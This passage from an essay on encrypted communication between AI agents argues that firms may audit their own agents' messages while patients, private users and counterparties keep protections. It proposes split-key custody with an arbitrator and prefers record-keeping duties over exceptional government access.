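Companies have a weaker claim to secrecy than people do. A firm is entitled to know what it has ordered its own software to do, and many company computers routinely scan messages before encryption, a practice that is alarming on a private phone. In the US, a corporation can't refuse to produce its records on the ground that they would incriminate it. Regulators can also require a firm to keep records and punish it if they are missing, which puts the burden on the firm without giving the state a key. Since 2021,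 US regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion because employees did business in messaging apps that the firms didn't archive.

This argument covers a firm's access to its own agents. It doesn't give the police or a software supplier the same right. A firm's messages may contain legal advice and trade secrets, and the firm can agree to let one auditor read them without agreeing to let every government do so. The argument also doesn't cover an agent that works for a private person. If somebody's agent writes to their doctor or lawyer, the message deserves the same protection as one they typed themselves. Otherwise people would lose their privacy by delegating a task, and more private correspondence would be exposed as agents came to write more of it.

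Even a firm's consent covers only its own secrets. A clinic's booking agent passes on patients' names and medical complaints, and a purchasing agent may mention an employee's illness to explain a delay. The patients and the employee haven't agreed to an audit. The clinic should use a separate key for each job, so that an auditor who investigates one booking can't read the rest, and it should tell patients who may get access. The custodians should log every request and destroy old keys when the clinic no longer needs the records.

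In Codex, OpenAI can decrypt the tasks that its models give to subagents, but the developer who owns the agents can't read them, which is the reverse of the usual situation. A court could presumably order OpenAI to decrypt the tasks, but a government backdoor wouldn't help the developer. Giving owners access to their own agents' instructions would be more useful and much less controversial.

The two owners may also disagree. The buyer's firm can't open the negotiation without revealing what the seller's agent wrote, and the seller may object to that. The firms could agree beforehand on two-of-three custody, with one key share for each firm and one for an arbitrator. Both firms together could then open the messages, as could either firm with the arbitrator's approval. Neither firm could open them alone or block an audit that the arbitrator considered justified. Under the earlier assumptions,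 a thief would have about a 2.8 per cent chance of getting the key, if the two firms and the arbitrator are independent.

This arrangement doesn't help if both owners are hiding the deal, for example because they are fixing prices. They can withhold or destroy their shares, and the arbitrator can't decrypt anything with its share alone. A law could require that outside custodians hold enough shares to decrypt the messages without either firm, but that would be exceptional access again, with its risks of theft and abuse, and the firms could still make their agents encrypt the incriminating part before sending it through the channel. For companies, a duty to keep readable records, with penalties severe enough to deter hiding them, seems better.
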